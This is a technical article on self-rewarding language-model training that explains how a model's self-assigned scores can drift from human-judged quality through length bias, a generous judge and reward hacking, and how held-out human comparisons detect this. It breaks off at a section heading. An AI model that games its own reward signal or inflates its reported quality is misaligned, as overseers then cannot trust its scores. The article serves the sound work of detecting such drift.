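# Human-judged evaluation sets for detecting drift in self-rewarding training

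## How self-rewarding training works and what can drift

Self-rewarding training uses a large language model's own scores to improve it. The model writes several responses to a prompt and grades them. Training then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. Developers repeat this for a few rounds, each starting from the model the previous round produced. People supply some examples at the start, but after that the scores come from the model.

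Self-rewarding training grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. In that method, people compare pairs of responses, developers train a separate reward model on those choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that the amount and quality of human data limit this approach, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve during training. They had the language model do the scoring itself, hoping that its judging would improve along with its writing. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) still uses this design in a system called SCORE, where one set of weights both writes research reports and evaluates them.

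Nothing inside the loop checks the scores, so they can rise while the responses stay the same or get worse. To detect this, developers need a human evaluation set, which contains prompts and responses that people have judged and that developers keep out of training.

### One iteration

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of judging. The self-rewarding loop starts from this fine-tuned model, which they call M1.

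A separate, fixed model writes new prompts. M1 samples four responses to each, with enough randomness that they differ. M1 then acts as the training judge. For each response, it reads the prompt, the response and a rubric, writes a short justification, and then gives a score from 0 to 5. The rubric gives one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Because the same response can score 4 one time and 5 the next, M1 judges each response three times and the scores are averaged. The response with the highest average becomes the chosen response, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected response.

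Take an invented prompt, "Why does bread go stale?"

| Response | Three scores | Average | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short and correct (the starch recrystallises) | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | none |
| B: mentions starch, explains nothing | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | none |
| C: long and fluent, blames drying alone, which is wrong | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | chosen |
| D: advice on storing bread | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 | rejected |

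A baker would pick A, but the training pair is C over D, and the judge's mistake becomes part of the training data. The pair records only which of the two scored higher, so this gap of more than two points counts the same as a gap of a third of a point would.

When the highest and lowest scores tie, there is no pair. Ties are common. In a re-implementation with the smaller model Mistral-7B, *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports between 3,588 and 3,696 pairs a round from 5,000 prompts, so more than a quarter of the prompts in each round added nothing to the training.

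The pairs then go into Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a training method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to the prompt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy made when the round began. The fraction is the factor by which a response's probability has changed since then. Its logarithm, the shift $s(y)$, is positive for a rise and negative for a fall. The constant $\beta$ (0.1 in Yuan and colleagues' runs) scales these shifts, and a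 larger value keeps the model closer to the reference. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scaled shifts into a number between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm makes the penalty small when that number is near 1. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

At the start of a round both shifts are 0, so the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of C by 4 and lowers that of D by 6. The difference is 10, which multiplied by 0.1 gives 1, and the loss drops to 0.31. The loss would be the same if C fell by 2 and D by 12. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further, and that the lost probability may go to text outside the training pairs. The judge has never scored that text, so the responses could drift somewhat even if the judge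 made no mistakes.

The choice of reference model also affects drift over several rounds. If each round uses its own starting model as the reference, $\beta$ constrains how far M2 moves from M1 and how far M3 moves from M2, but it doesn't directly constrain how far M3 moves from M1.

### Training the judge on its own judgments

In this loop, the self-made pairs train only the model's writing, and any change in its judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that failing to train the judging makes gains level off quickly, or lets the model overfit the judge's scores (known as reward hacking). It proposes giving the same model a third role as meta-judge, in which it compares two of its own judgments of one response and picks the more accurate one.

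The experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with seven responses to each prompt and eleven judgments of each response. For every prompt the procedure picks the response whose scores vary most, on the reasoning that the judge is least certain there. Eleven judgments make 55 possible pairs. The meta-judge compares each pair twice with the order swapped, because it tends to favour one position, and a win from the less favoured position counts for more: if judgments placed first win 60 percent of the time, a win from first place counts 0.4 and a win from second place 0.6. From these results the procedure fits an Elo rating for each judgment, as in chess, choosing the ratings that best account for the wins and losses. The judgments with the highest and lowest ratings form a pair, and DPO trains on it just as it does on a pair of responses. Of the four rounds, only the first two included judgment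 pairs. (The paper also gives the label M1 to the model after its first DPO round, where Yuan and colleagues give it to the model before any, so the two papers' iterations are off by one.)

None of this brings in information from outside the model. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), a survey of the technique, lists shared model biases as an unsolved problem. If a meta-judge rates overly generous judgments as accurate, it will train the judge to be generous. SCORE has a related problem because it rewards its evaluator for choosing rubrics that lead to stable and reproducible reports, which a wrong rubric can also do.

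### Three measures of progress

Suppose the training judge gave M1's responses an average of 3.5 and M3's an average of 4.4. If people score the same responses on the same scale, the judge's score splits into two parts:

judge's score = human score + judge–human gap

The rise of 0.9 could come entirely from better quality, or it could equally combine a fall of 0.3 in quality with a widening of 1.2 in the gap. The training judge's scores show only the total change, so they cannot distinguish these cases. Averaging more of its judgments reduces random variation but does not change the gap. A self-rewarding policy "learns only what its judge rewards" (*Consistency Is Not Validity*, 2026), and the loop tends to widen the gap because choosing the highest-scoring of several responses selects overrated ones, like C, more often than chance would.

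An external judge, a separate model such as GPT-4 that evaluates the run without training it, improves on self-judging because it does not change from round to round and will catch errors that it doesn't share with the model being trained. But it shares many of that model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same wrong answer. Judges in that work overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from their own provider or family. An external judge that would also answer that bread goes stale by drying out will confirm the high score for C.

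Adding judges helps less than one would expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, and that the correlation was stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, including judges from different companies. In up to 28 percent of their comparisons, a significant difference between two systems disappeared once they allowed for shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls the extreme case "meta-evaluation drift", in which models evaluating models come to agree with each other while moving away from human judgment.

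A fixed judge can also become less reliable when the cases it judges change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this loss of agreement with people "judge drift". It can happen in self-rewarding training, which changes the cases every round by design.

That leaves human judgment as the standard of quality wherever there is no direct test, such as running a program to see whether it works. Human judgment can also shift over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) found that the share of "both are bad" votes rose significantly for seventeen of eighteen unchanged models. The average rise across all eighteen was 1.4 percentage points a month. Subtracting the trend on other unchanged models removed most of the rise. For a self-rewarding run, this is a reason to have people judge M1's responses again alongside M3's, instead of comparing new ratings of M3 with old ratings of M1.

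### Drift, degradation and saturation

Drift is a change across iterations, in what the judge rewards or what the model produces, that moves the judge's scores away from human-judged quality. Degradation is a fall in human-judged or verified quality from one iteration to a later one. Saturation means quality stops rising but does not fall. The invented scores below, on the 0 to 5 scale, show each separately.

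| | Training judge (M1, M2, M3) | Human raters (M1, M2, M3) | Judge–human gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 3.5, 3.9, 4.4 | 3.4, 3.5, 3.6 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 |
| Degradation | 3.5, 3.7, 3.3 | 3.4, 3.6, 3.2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Saturation | 3.5, 3.8, 3.8 | 3.4, 3.7, 3.7 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 |

In the drift row, quality is still improving, but much more slowly than the judge's scores rise. In the degradation row, the judge's scores fall along with quality, so a developer watching them would stop the run. Drift and degradation can also occur together. For example, the judge's scores might be 3.5, 3.9 and 4.4 while people's scores are 3.4, 3.5 and 3.2. This combination is dangerous because the judge's scores are the same as in the drift row, so a developer who sees only those scores can't tell that quality has fallen.

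One well-described cause of saturation is that the chosen and rejected responses grow more alike over the rounds. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) shows this by comparing the model's internal representations of them. The size of the DPO update depends on how far apart those representations are, so the updates shrink towards nothing. Flat training scores are weak evidence of saturation, though, because a judge that already gives nearly everything the maximum score of 5 can't score better responses any higher. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports scores crowding towards the maximum in this way.

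### Drift in the responses and drift in the judging

Because one model both writes and judges the responses, a rise in its average score combines a change in the responses with a change in the judging. Scoring M3's responses with M1 as the judge separates the two. If M1 gives M3's responses in the drift row an average of 3.9, then by M1's standards the responses account for 0.4 of the 0.9 rise, and the other 0.5 comes from M3 scoring the same responses more generously. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a similar contrast for deployed systems. Its tests keep the responses fixed and judge them again with a smaller model or a stricter prompt, so any change in score must come from the judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports a real case in which the average score for the starting model's responses rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 after two rounds of judge training.

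This re-scoring needs no human labour, but it can't show whether either change was an improvement. People rated M3's responses only 0.2 above M1's, so half of the apparent gain of 0.4 was drift in the responses, which had moved towards things that M1 already overrated. To detect this drift, people have to compare different iterations' responses to the same prompts.

The judging needs a different check. DPO uses only the order of the scores, so a judge that starts scoring every response half a point higher does no harm to the next round until scores begin to tie at the top of the scale. It does harm when it starts ranking worse responses above better ones. To detect this, developers have M1, M2 and M3 each score a fixed set of responses that people have ranked, then measure judge agreement, which is how often the model's order matches the human one.

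Neither check can replace the other. M3 may write better than M1 but judge worse, and the damage would then appear only in M4. Judge agreement can also stay steady on the old ranked responses while the judge errs on the new kinds of responses the model now writes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that a judge's accuracy on fixed data, such as the ranked set, can be a poor predictor of how well it works as a training signal, and that judges from the middle of their own training sometimes worked better than later versions.

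### What "held out" requires

Both checks need held-out data, meaning data that the model has not trained on and that developers have not used to decide which version of the model to keep.

The second condition is easier to forget. A training round produces many checkpoints, or saved versions of the model, and developers have to pick one. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good, each with a true win rate of 50 percent against M1, and developers measure each on a separate set of 100 human comparisons. Chance moves each result by about 5 points, so the best of the five will show about 56 percent on average. Developers who reported that figure would be mistaking luck for progress, and if the model were getting worse, the same luck could hide the decline.

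To evaluate responses, Yuan and colleagues selected checkpoints by having another model, Claude 2, compare outputs on 253 validation prompts, then ran the final comparisons on 256 different test prompts, some of which people also judged. They separated selection from testing less strictly when evaluating the models as judges. They tried two versions of the judging prompt on the human-ranked test set, where one reached 65.1 percent agreement and the other 26.6 percent, and later used the same set to track agreement from M1 to M3. The gap between the prompts is too wide to be due to sampling, and since all three models used the same prompt, the choice probably did little to distort the trend between them. However, comparing the prompts on this set means it is not a fully independent measure of the judge's absolute accuracy.

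## Human comparison of responses from successive iterations

The most direct way to find out whether a self-rewarding run has made a model worse is to show people responses from two iterations side by side and ask which they prefer.

### Running a comparison

Developers first draw prompts at random from the held-out set, before anyone has read the responses, so that nobody can pick prompts on which the new model does well. Each iteration then answers every prompt under the same settings, including instructions, randomness and length limit.

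A script pairs the responses, removes the models' names and randomly chooses which response in each pair appears first. Both people and models can favour a response because of its position. If M3's response always came first, a preference for the first response would look like an improvement in M3. With random ordering, the preference remains but helps M3 about as often as it hurts.

Self-rewarding training can change the length and layout of responses. A rater who knows this may guess which response came from the later model, even when the models' names are removed.

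The rater then chooses A, B or a tie. *RbtAct* (2026), which concerns models that write feedback on scientific papers, used this format with experts, who chose between two anonymous reviews and then rated each from 1 to 5 on how actionable, specific, well grounded, relevant and helpful it was. Ratings like these are useful for detecting drift because they can show one quality declining while another improves. For example, M3 might win more comparisons than M2 because its responses are clearer, even though its accuracy ratings are lower, and votes alone would not show that decline.

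If several people judge each pair, the majority vote gives one result per prompt. Developers need a rule for the case where three raters give three different answers, and counting it as a tie is a reasonable one. They should also keep the individual votes, since a majority of two to one and a unanimous vote look the same afterwards. The results then become a win rate, here with each tie counted as half a win:

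$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

Under this definition, a win rate of 50 percent means the two models are evenly matched. Some papers count only wins in the win rate, so two equal models that often tie will both score well under 50 percent.

Automatic judges vote on the same pairs. Lambert reproduces a widely used judging prompt that asks a model for one of three verdicts, as a human rater would give, and tells it to ignore the order and length of the responses. A judge may not follow that instruction, so showing it each pair in both orders is safer. The training judge can also vote by scoring both responses, with its vote going to the one it scores higher.

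Developers compare every iteration against the same opponent and plot the human and automatic win rates on the same axes, with iterations along the bottom. A widening gap between the training judge's line and the human line indicates drift, and a fall in the human line indicates degradation.

### The 50-prompt evaluation of 2024

Yuan and colleagues ran a small version of this check on their Llama 2 70B models. They picked 50 of their 256 test prompts at random and paired each iteration's response with one from a supervised baseline. The baseline was the same model fine-tuned only on human-written answers, without the examples of judging that M1 also received. Three authors voted blind on each pair, and the majority decided. GPT-4 judged the same three match-ups on all 256 prompts. The figures below are percentages, and the last two columns were calculated from the published results using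 the formula above.

| Model facing the baseline | People: win / tie / loss | GPT-4: win / tie / loss | Win rate, people | Win rate, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 28 / 26 / 46 | 30.5 / 38.7 / 30.9 | 41 | 49.8 |
| M2 | 56 / 24 / 20 | 49.2 / 36.3 / 14.5 | 68 | 67.4 |
| M3 | 66 / 16 / 18 | 62.5 / 27.7 / 9.8 | 74 | 76.4 |

People and GPT-4 ranked the three models in the same order, and by both measures the gain was larger from M1 to M2 than from M2 to M3. In the human evaluation, the first gain was 27 points, which is too large to attribute to chance even with 50 prompts. The second was 6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

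The human and GPT-4 evaluations agree less on the details than on the order of the models. GPT-4's evaluation put M1 level with the baseline, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that adding examples of judging to the training data had not hurt the model's ability to follow instructions. The human raters preferred the baseline to M1 on 23 prompts and M1 to the baseline on only 14. That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the judging examples may have done some harm. If they did make M1 worse, part of M2's gain over M1 only made up for that loss.

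From M2 to M3, human-judged wins against the baseline rose from 28 to 33, ties fell from 12 to 8, and losses fell only from 10 to 9. In GPT-4's judgments, losses fell by about a third. Checks for degradation should include losses as well as the win rate, because a model can win more often while still failing on a persistent minority of prompts.

GPT-4 also recorded about 12 points more ties than people did in every match-up. One likely reason is that GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the experiment recorded a tie whenever its two verdicts disagreed. Some of its ties therefore reflect an unstable verdict on a close pair, whereas the human raters voted directly on each pair. The GPT-4 and human figures also cover different numbers of prompts. GPT-4's votes on the same 50 prompts would make a cleaner comparison. They would also show how often it agreed with people on individual prompts,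 which the totals can't show because two evaluators can disagree about many pairs and still produce similar totals.

Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary, and their human evaluation has several limits. It tested whether GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones and did not compare human votes with the scores the models gave their own responses. It is therefore evidence more about the external judge than about the training judge. Blinding may have been imperfect, because the raters knew the project and the responses more than doubled in length between M1 and M3. The comparison also started at M1, so it covered only two rounds of self-rewarding.

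People judged only the checkpoints that Claude 2, an outside model, had already selected. A developer who relied on the training judge alone might have kept a later and worse version, and the human results don't show how people would have rated it.

### Choosing the opponent

In this evaluation, human raters compared every iteration with the same baseline, and none compared M3 with M2. A fixed baseline puts all the iterations on one scale and shows the total change since the start of the run, which makes it suitable for a plot.

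A vote against the baseline records which response was better, but not by how much. Suppose M3 beat the baseline on the same 28 prompts as M2, and on five more. People might still have preferred M2's response to M3's on all 28, in which case M2 would have won a direct comparison on most of the 50 prompts. This is unlikely, but the human votes do not rule it out.

A fixed opponent can also be too weak or too strong. Once a model beats a weak opponent on nearly every prompt, further improvement can barely raise its win rate, and a moderate decline may not lower it if the worse responses still win. Against a much stronger opponent, the model loses most votes. In AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test where GPT-4 compares responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo, M1 won 9.94 percent of comparisons, M2 15.38 percent and M3 20.44 percent. M3 could have improved or worsened on many of the prompts it lost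 without changing the outcome.

Comparing each model with the previous iteration avoids both problems, because successive models are usually close in quality. GPT-4's votes in Yuan and colleagues show that this comparison is more sensitive. M3's win rate against the baseline was 9 points higher than M2's. When M3 was compared directly with M2, it won 47.7 percent of comparisons and lost 12.5 percent. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate was 67.6 percent, nearly 18 points above an even split.

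What this opponent can hide is a slow change over several rounds, because preferences do not always chain. M2 can beat M1, and M3 can beat M2, while M1 beats M3. Three invented raters are enough to produce this:

| Rater | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | M3 | M2 | M1 |
| Ben | M2 | M1 | M3 |
| Chloe | M1 | M3 | M2 |

Ana and Ben prefer M2 to M1. Ana and Chloe prefer M3 to M2. Each new model therefore beats the previous one by two votes to one, and a developer who compares only successive models sees steady progress. But Ben and Chloe prefer M1 to M3, so by majority vote the last model is worse than the first.

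The same thing can happen with a single rater. Each round might make the explanations a little livelier but drop one important qualification. A rater comparing M2 with M1, M3 with M2, or M4 with M3 would notice the livelier prose and miss the omission. If the same rater compared M4 with M1, they would see that three qualifications were missing and prefer the older response. Self-rewarding training could plausibly produce this pattern because each round pushes the model a little further toward the training judge's preferences.

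With enough match-ups, developers can test whether votes chain. Elo ratings assume that each model has a single strength and that only the difference in strength affects the odds of winning. If that holds, then:

$$\text{odds}(M_3 \text{ over } M_2) = \frac{\text{odds}(M_3 \text{ over baseline})}{\text{odds}(M_2 \text{ over baseline})}$$

GPT-4's win rates give M3 odds of about 3.24 to 1 against the baseline and M2 odds of about 2.07 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives predicted odds of 1.57 to 1 for M3 over M2, a win rate of 61 percent. M3's actual win rate in the direct comparison was 67.6 percent. A gap of that size could be chance with 256 prompts. GPT-4 also preferred M3 to M1 by a wide margin, so its votes contain no cycle. The human votes can't be tested this way because people didn't compare the iterations directly.

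A sensible design has people compare each new model with both the previous one and M1. M1 is a better fixed opponent than a separate baseline because any difference from it comes from the self-rewarding rounds. A loss to the previous model shows that the latest round did harm. If a model beats the previous one but loses to M1, that shows the damage built up across rounds. With the 50 prompts and three raters used in the 2024 evaluation, comparing M2 with M1, M3 with M2 and M3 with M1 would take 450 votes, the same number as that evaluation's three match-ups.

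### Human judgment in later self-rewarding papers

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* observes that most work building on the original method has tried to improve the model's judging. Three papers from 2025 that train models on their own judgments make little use of human comparison of the responses. Three papers are too few to describe the field, and companies may run human comparisons they don't publish, but the papers show what researchers have used instead.

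In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math. The model generates several candidates for the next step of a solution, compares them in pairs and trains on the best and worst. They measured the successive models, M1 to M4, by accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. For final answers, this is better than a human vote because the answers can be checked against a key.

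Zhang and colleagues point out that a correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning in the steps leading to it. Between M1 and M4, the larger model's solutions to MATH benchmark problems shrank from an average of 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step grew by more than half. They take this as a sign that the individual steps became better. Accuracy on final answers can't confirm that, since a longer step might contain better reasoning or might only merge two old ones. People who know some mathematics could read M1's and M4's solutions to the same problem and say which reasoning they find sounder. The paper used human judgments only to check GPT-4o as a judge of mathematical work.

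*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* deals with general instructions, most of which have no answer key, but its main experiments rely on automatic evaluation. GPT-4 compares the model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's, GPT-4o scores answers to 80 multi-turn questions, and two benchmarks test general knowledge and school mathematics. For one model under ordinary self-rewarding training, the raw win rate kept rising after M1 while the length-controlled win rate fell. The paper reasonably interprets this as a false improvement caused by longer responses. Having people compare M3's responses with M1's would have tested that interpretation directly.

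In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) kept the judge fixed while the model it scored went on learning, so their experiment has no successive judges like M1, M2 and M3. A program checked most of the answers. For problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus competition, the researchers marked the final results by hand because the checking software had rejected some correct answers written in the wrong format. Without hand marking, a model that had only learned the format would have seemed to have learned mathematics. The same problem occurred on an easier set of integrals, where the model's starting score was low mostly because of formatting and its real accuracy was 54 percent.

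The table sets these papers beside the 2024 evaluation.

| Work | Iterations covered | Test material | Human comparison of iterations | Other human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues (2024) | M1 to M3 | 50 prompts for people, 256 for GPT-4 | Each against a fixed baseline, three author votes per pair | Human rankings used to test the model's judging |
| Zhang and colleagues (2025) | M1 to M4 | Six mathematics benchmarks | None | A check of GPT-4o as judge |
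| *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) | Starting model and three rounds | 805 instructions, 80 multi-turn questions, two benchmarks | None in the main experiments | Labelled preference pairs used to test the model's judging |
| Simonds and colleagues (2025) | No successive judges | Arithmetic puzzles and integration problems | None | Final integration answers marked by hand |

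Some newer methods drop the written judgment. *Co-RL* (2026) describes several, including one that rewards an answer when it matches the majority of the model's own answers to the same question. Researchers can check these rewards without raters when the question has a known answer. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) does so by counting how often wrong answers earn a reward and how often right answers don't. Researchers can't make these counts for requests that have no known correct answer, such as "help me word this apology".

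In an experiment outside self-rewarding training, *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) had four of its authors annotate 150 examples and rank the responses of seven models. Their ranking closely matched a model judge's, except that they placed one model second to last, lower than the judge had. They found its responses, which were far longer than the others', wordy and full of unnecessary information. A judge can therefore agree with people about six models and misjudge the seventh, so checking the judge against people on M1 and M2 is not enough to validate its verdict on M3.

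## Separating longer responses from better ones

The rising AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates of the 2024 models came with much longer responses.

| Model | Average length (characters) | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1,092 | 9.94% |
| M2 | 1,552 | 15.38% |
| M3 | 2,552 | 20.44% |

Yuan and colleagues say length may be a factor in these results and call for further study. Each round added about 5 points to the win rate, although the first lengthened the average response by 460 characters and the second by 1,000. These averages are compatible with some of the gain being bias, if GPT-4 favours long responses as such, or improvement, if the longer responses covered more of what the user asked. The raters in the 50-prompt human evaluation also preferred the later models, but people may favour length too.

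### How a small preference compounds

A training judge needs only a slight preference for length to produce steady growth. Suppose M1's responses to a prompt vary in length with a standard deviation of 300 characters, and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with length. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four lies about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean and the worst about the same distance below. The chosen response is then longer than the rejected one by an average of

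$$0.2 \times 2.06 \times 300 \approx 124 \text{ characters}$$

Someone reading the pairs would probably miss this lean towards length, because the chosen response would be the shorter one in almost four pairs out of ten. But Yuan and colleagues trained M2 on 3,964 pairs and M3 on 6,942. Random errors mostly cancel out over that many pairs, but a consistent lean does not.

M2 then writes longer responses, and the judge compares these only with each other. A response that was long for M1 is ordinary for M2, so training keeps favouring longer responses until the judge starts to penalise excess length. If every round made responses 40 percent longer, three rounds would make them 2.7 times as long. $\beta$ would do little to prevent this because it limits only the change within a round.

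Many judges favour longer responses. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had ten reward models score GPT-4's responses when it was asked to be concise, given no special instruction, or asked to be detailed. The average scores were 1.16, 3.23 and 4.09, and all ten models scored the concise responses lowest and the detailed ones highest. Some of this preference may be deserved, since a detailed response usually contains more information.

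Reward models can also prefer shorter responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. Four of the five were less accurate when the correct solution was the wordy one, and the accuracy of one of them fell from 81.2 to 56.2 percent. Developers should therefore measure whether their own judge prefers longer or shorter responses before correcting for length.

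### Length control inside the loop

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* changes how the loop picks its training pairs. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest average scores among the responses to a prompt, and let $\rho$ be a number between 0 and 1. Two score ranges count as near-ties:

$$\text{top tier} = [(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min},\; S_{\max}]$$

$$\text{bottom tier} = [S_{\min},\; (1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}]$$

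The chosen response is the shortest in the top tier, and the rejected response is the longest in the bottom tier. With $\rho = 0.3$, each tier covers 30 percent of the distance between the lowest and highest scores. Here are seven invented responses:

| Response | Score | Length | Tier at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 2,600 | top |
| B | 4.3 | 1,900 | top |
| C | 4.1 | 1,400 | top |
| D | 3.7 | 1,700 | neither |
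| E | 3.1 | 1,500 | bottom |
| F | 2.9 | 2,100 | bottom |
| G | 2.6 | 900 | bottom |

The top tier runs from 4.0 to 4.6 and the bottom tier from 2.6 to 3.2. Length control changes the pair from A over G, where the chosen response is 1,700 characters longer, to C over F, where it is 700 characters shorter. It also reduces the difference in score from 2.0 points to 1.2, so the judge is more likely to have the order wrong. At $\rho = 0.1$ the tiers would contain only A and G, and length control would have no effect. Above 0.5 the tiers would overlap, and the loop could choose a response that scored lower than the one it rejected.

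The experiment gave the following results on AlpacaEval 2.0. "Self-rewarding" is the comparison run without judge training.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92% | 22.57% | 1,899 |
| After fine-tuning on judging examples | 25.47% | 25.10% | 1,943 |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 26.93% | 27.12% | 1,983 |
| Self-rewarding, round 2 | 30.38% | 29.77% | 1,940 |
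| Self-rewarding, round 3 | 34.87% | 34.59% | 1,967 |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 1 | 27.85% | 27.62% | 1,949 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 2 | 32.66% | 33.29% | 2,001 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 3 | 35.45% | 37.24% | 2,064 |
| Meta-rewarding, round 4 | 39.44% | 39.45% | 2,003 |

The meta-rewarding model gained 16.5 points in length-controlled win rate, as judged by GPT-4, while its responses grew by about 5 percent, so length can explain little of that gain. It is less clear how much $\rho$ helped limit length. The paper describes both runs as length-controlled, but its appendix shows that the self-rewarding run kept $\rho$ at 0 for the first three rounds, though in the first it dropped pairs whose chosen response exceeded 2,500 characters. Responses still stayed near 1,950 characters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already wrote much longer responses than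 M1 in the 2024 experiment, which may have left less room for growth.

A more direct test of $\rho$ comes from the fourth self-rewarding round, which the researchers ran with several settings from the same round-3 model.

| Setting in round 4 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 3, for comparison | 34.87% | 34.59% | 1,967 |
| ρ = 0 (no control) | 34.68% | 36.11% | 2,063 |
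| ρ = 0.1 | 35.49% | 35.37% | 2,005 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 35.83% | 31.95% | 1,806 |
| Dropping responses over 2,500 characters | 32.90% | 33.33% | 1,982 |

Without length control, the raw win rate rose by 1.5 points over round 3 and the length-controlled rate fell by 0.2, as one would expect if GPT-4 were rewarding the extra length. These differences are small, though. A win rate near 35 percent over 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, and each setting had one training run. At $\rho = 0.3$, the raw rate fell by 2.6 points while the controlled rate rose by 1, so developers deciding whether to keep that model would need people to read its responses.

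Judgments can also grow longer. The meta-judge tended to choose wordy judgments, so the researchers excluded pairs whose chosen judgment exceeded 1,100 characters in the first round and 1,000 in the second. They also tried replacing the training judge with a separate reward model, Starling-RM-34B. After one round, the length-controlled win rate was 24.63 percent, compared with 27.85 percent when the model judged its own responses. They suspect Starling's length bias caused the gap.

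### How the length-controlled win rate works

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to GPT-4's preferences:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\text{sd}(\Delta L)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

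$P$ is the probability that GPT-4 prefers model $m$ to baseline $b$ on prompt $x$. The first term is the model's general advantage. In the second term, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, and $\phi$ measures how strongly that difference affects GPT-4's preference. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the difference on a common scale, and tanh flattens out, so each additional paragraph has less effect. The last term adjusts for prompts on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak.

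Setting $\Delta L$ to zero removes the length term, and averaging the predictions over all prompts gives the length-controlled win rate. Suppose that for one prompt the model term is −0.6, the length term is +0.4 and the prompt term is 0. The sum is −0.2, which corresponds to a 45 percent chance of winning, compared with 35 percent without the length term.

The adjustment makes the score much harder to inflate. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be brief or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, but its length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. The adjustment also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. Responses from GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline, average 2,049 characters, almost the same as those from the later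 meta-rewarding models, so there was little length difference to correct for in those runs. The adjustment would matter more for the 2024 models, whose average response length was well below the baseline's at first and well above it later.

For a given model, the method assumes that extra length sways GPT-4 equally on every prompt, whether the user wants a one-word answer or an essay. It also attributes to length the effect of anything else that varies with length. Dubois and colleagues exploited this by cutting GPT-4's responses down to a few characters, except where they were good and about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7 percent, but the regression attributed the losses to shortness and gave a controlled rate of 25.9 percent. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi$ brought that down to 12.2 percent. The method also has difficulty when a model's responses are nearly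 always longer than the baseline's, because the regression then has to extrapolate to a case with little data.

Some sensitivity to length remains even in ordinary use. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied one model's controlled win rate between 23 and 29 percent by changing only the length the model was told to aim for.

### How far people prefer longer responses

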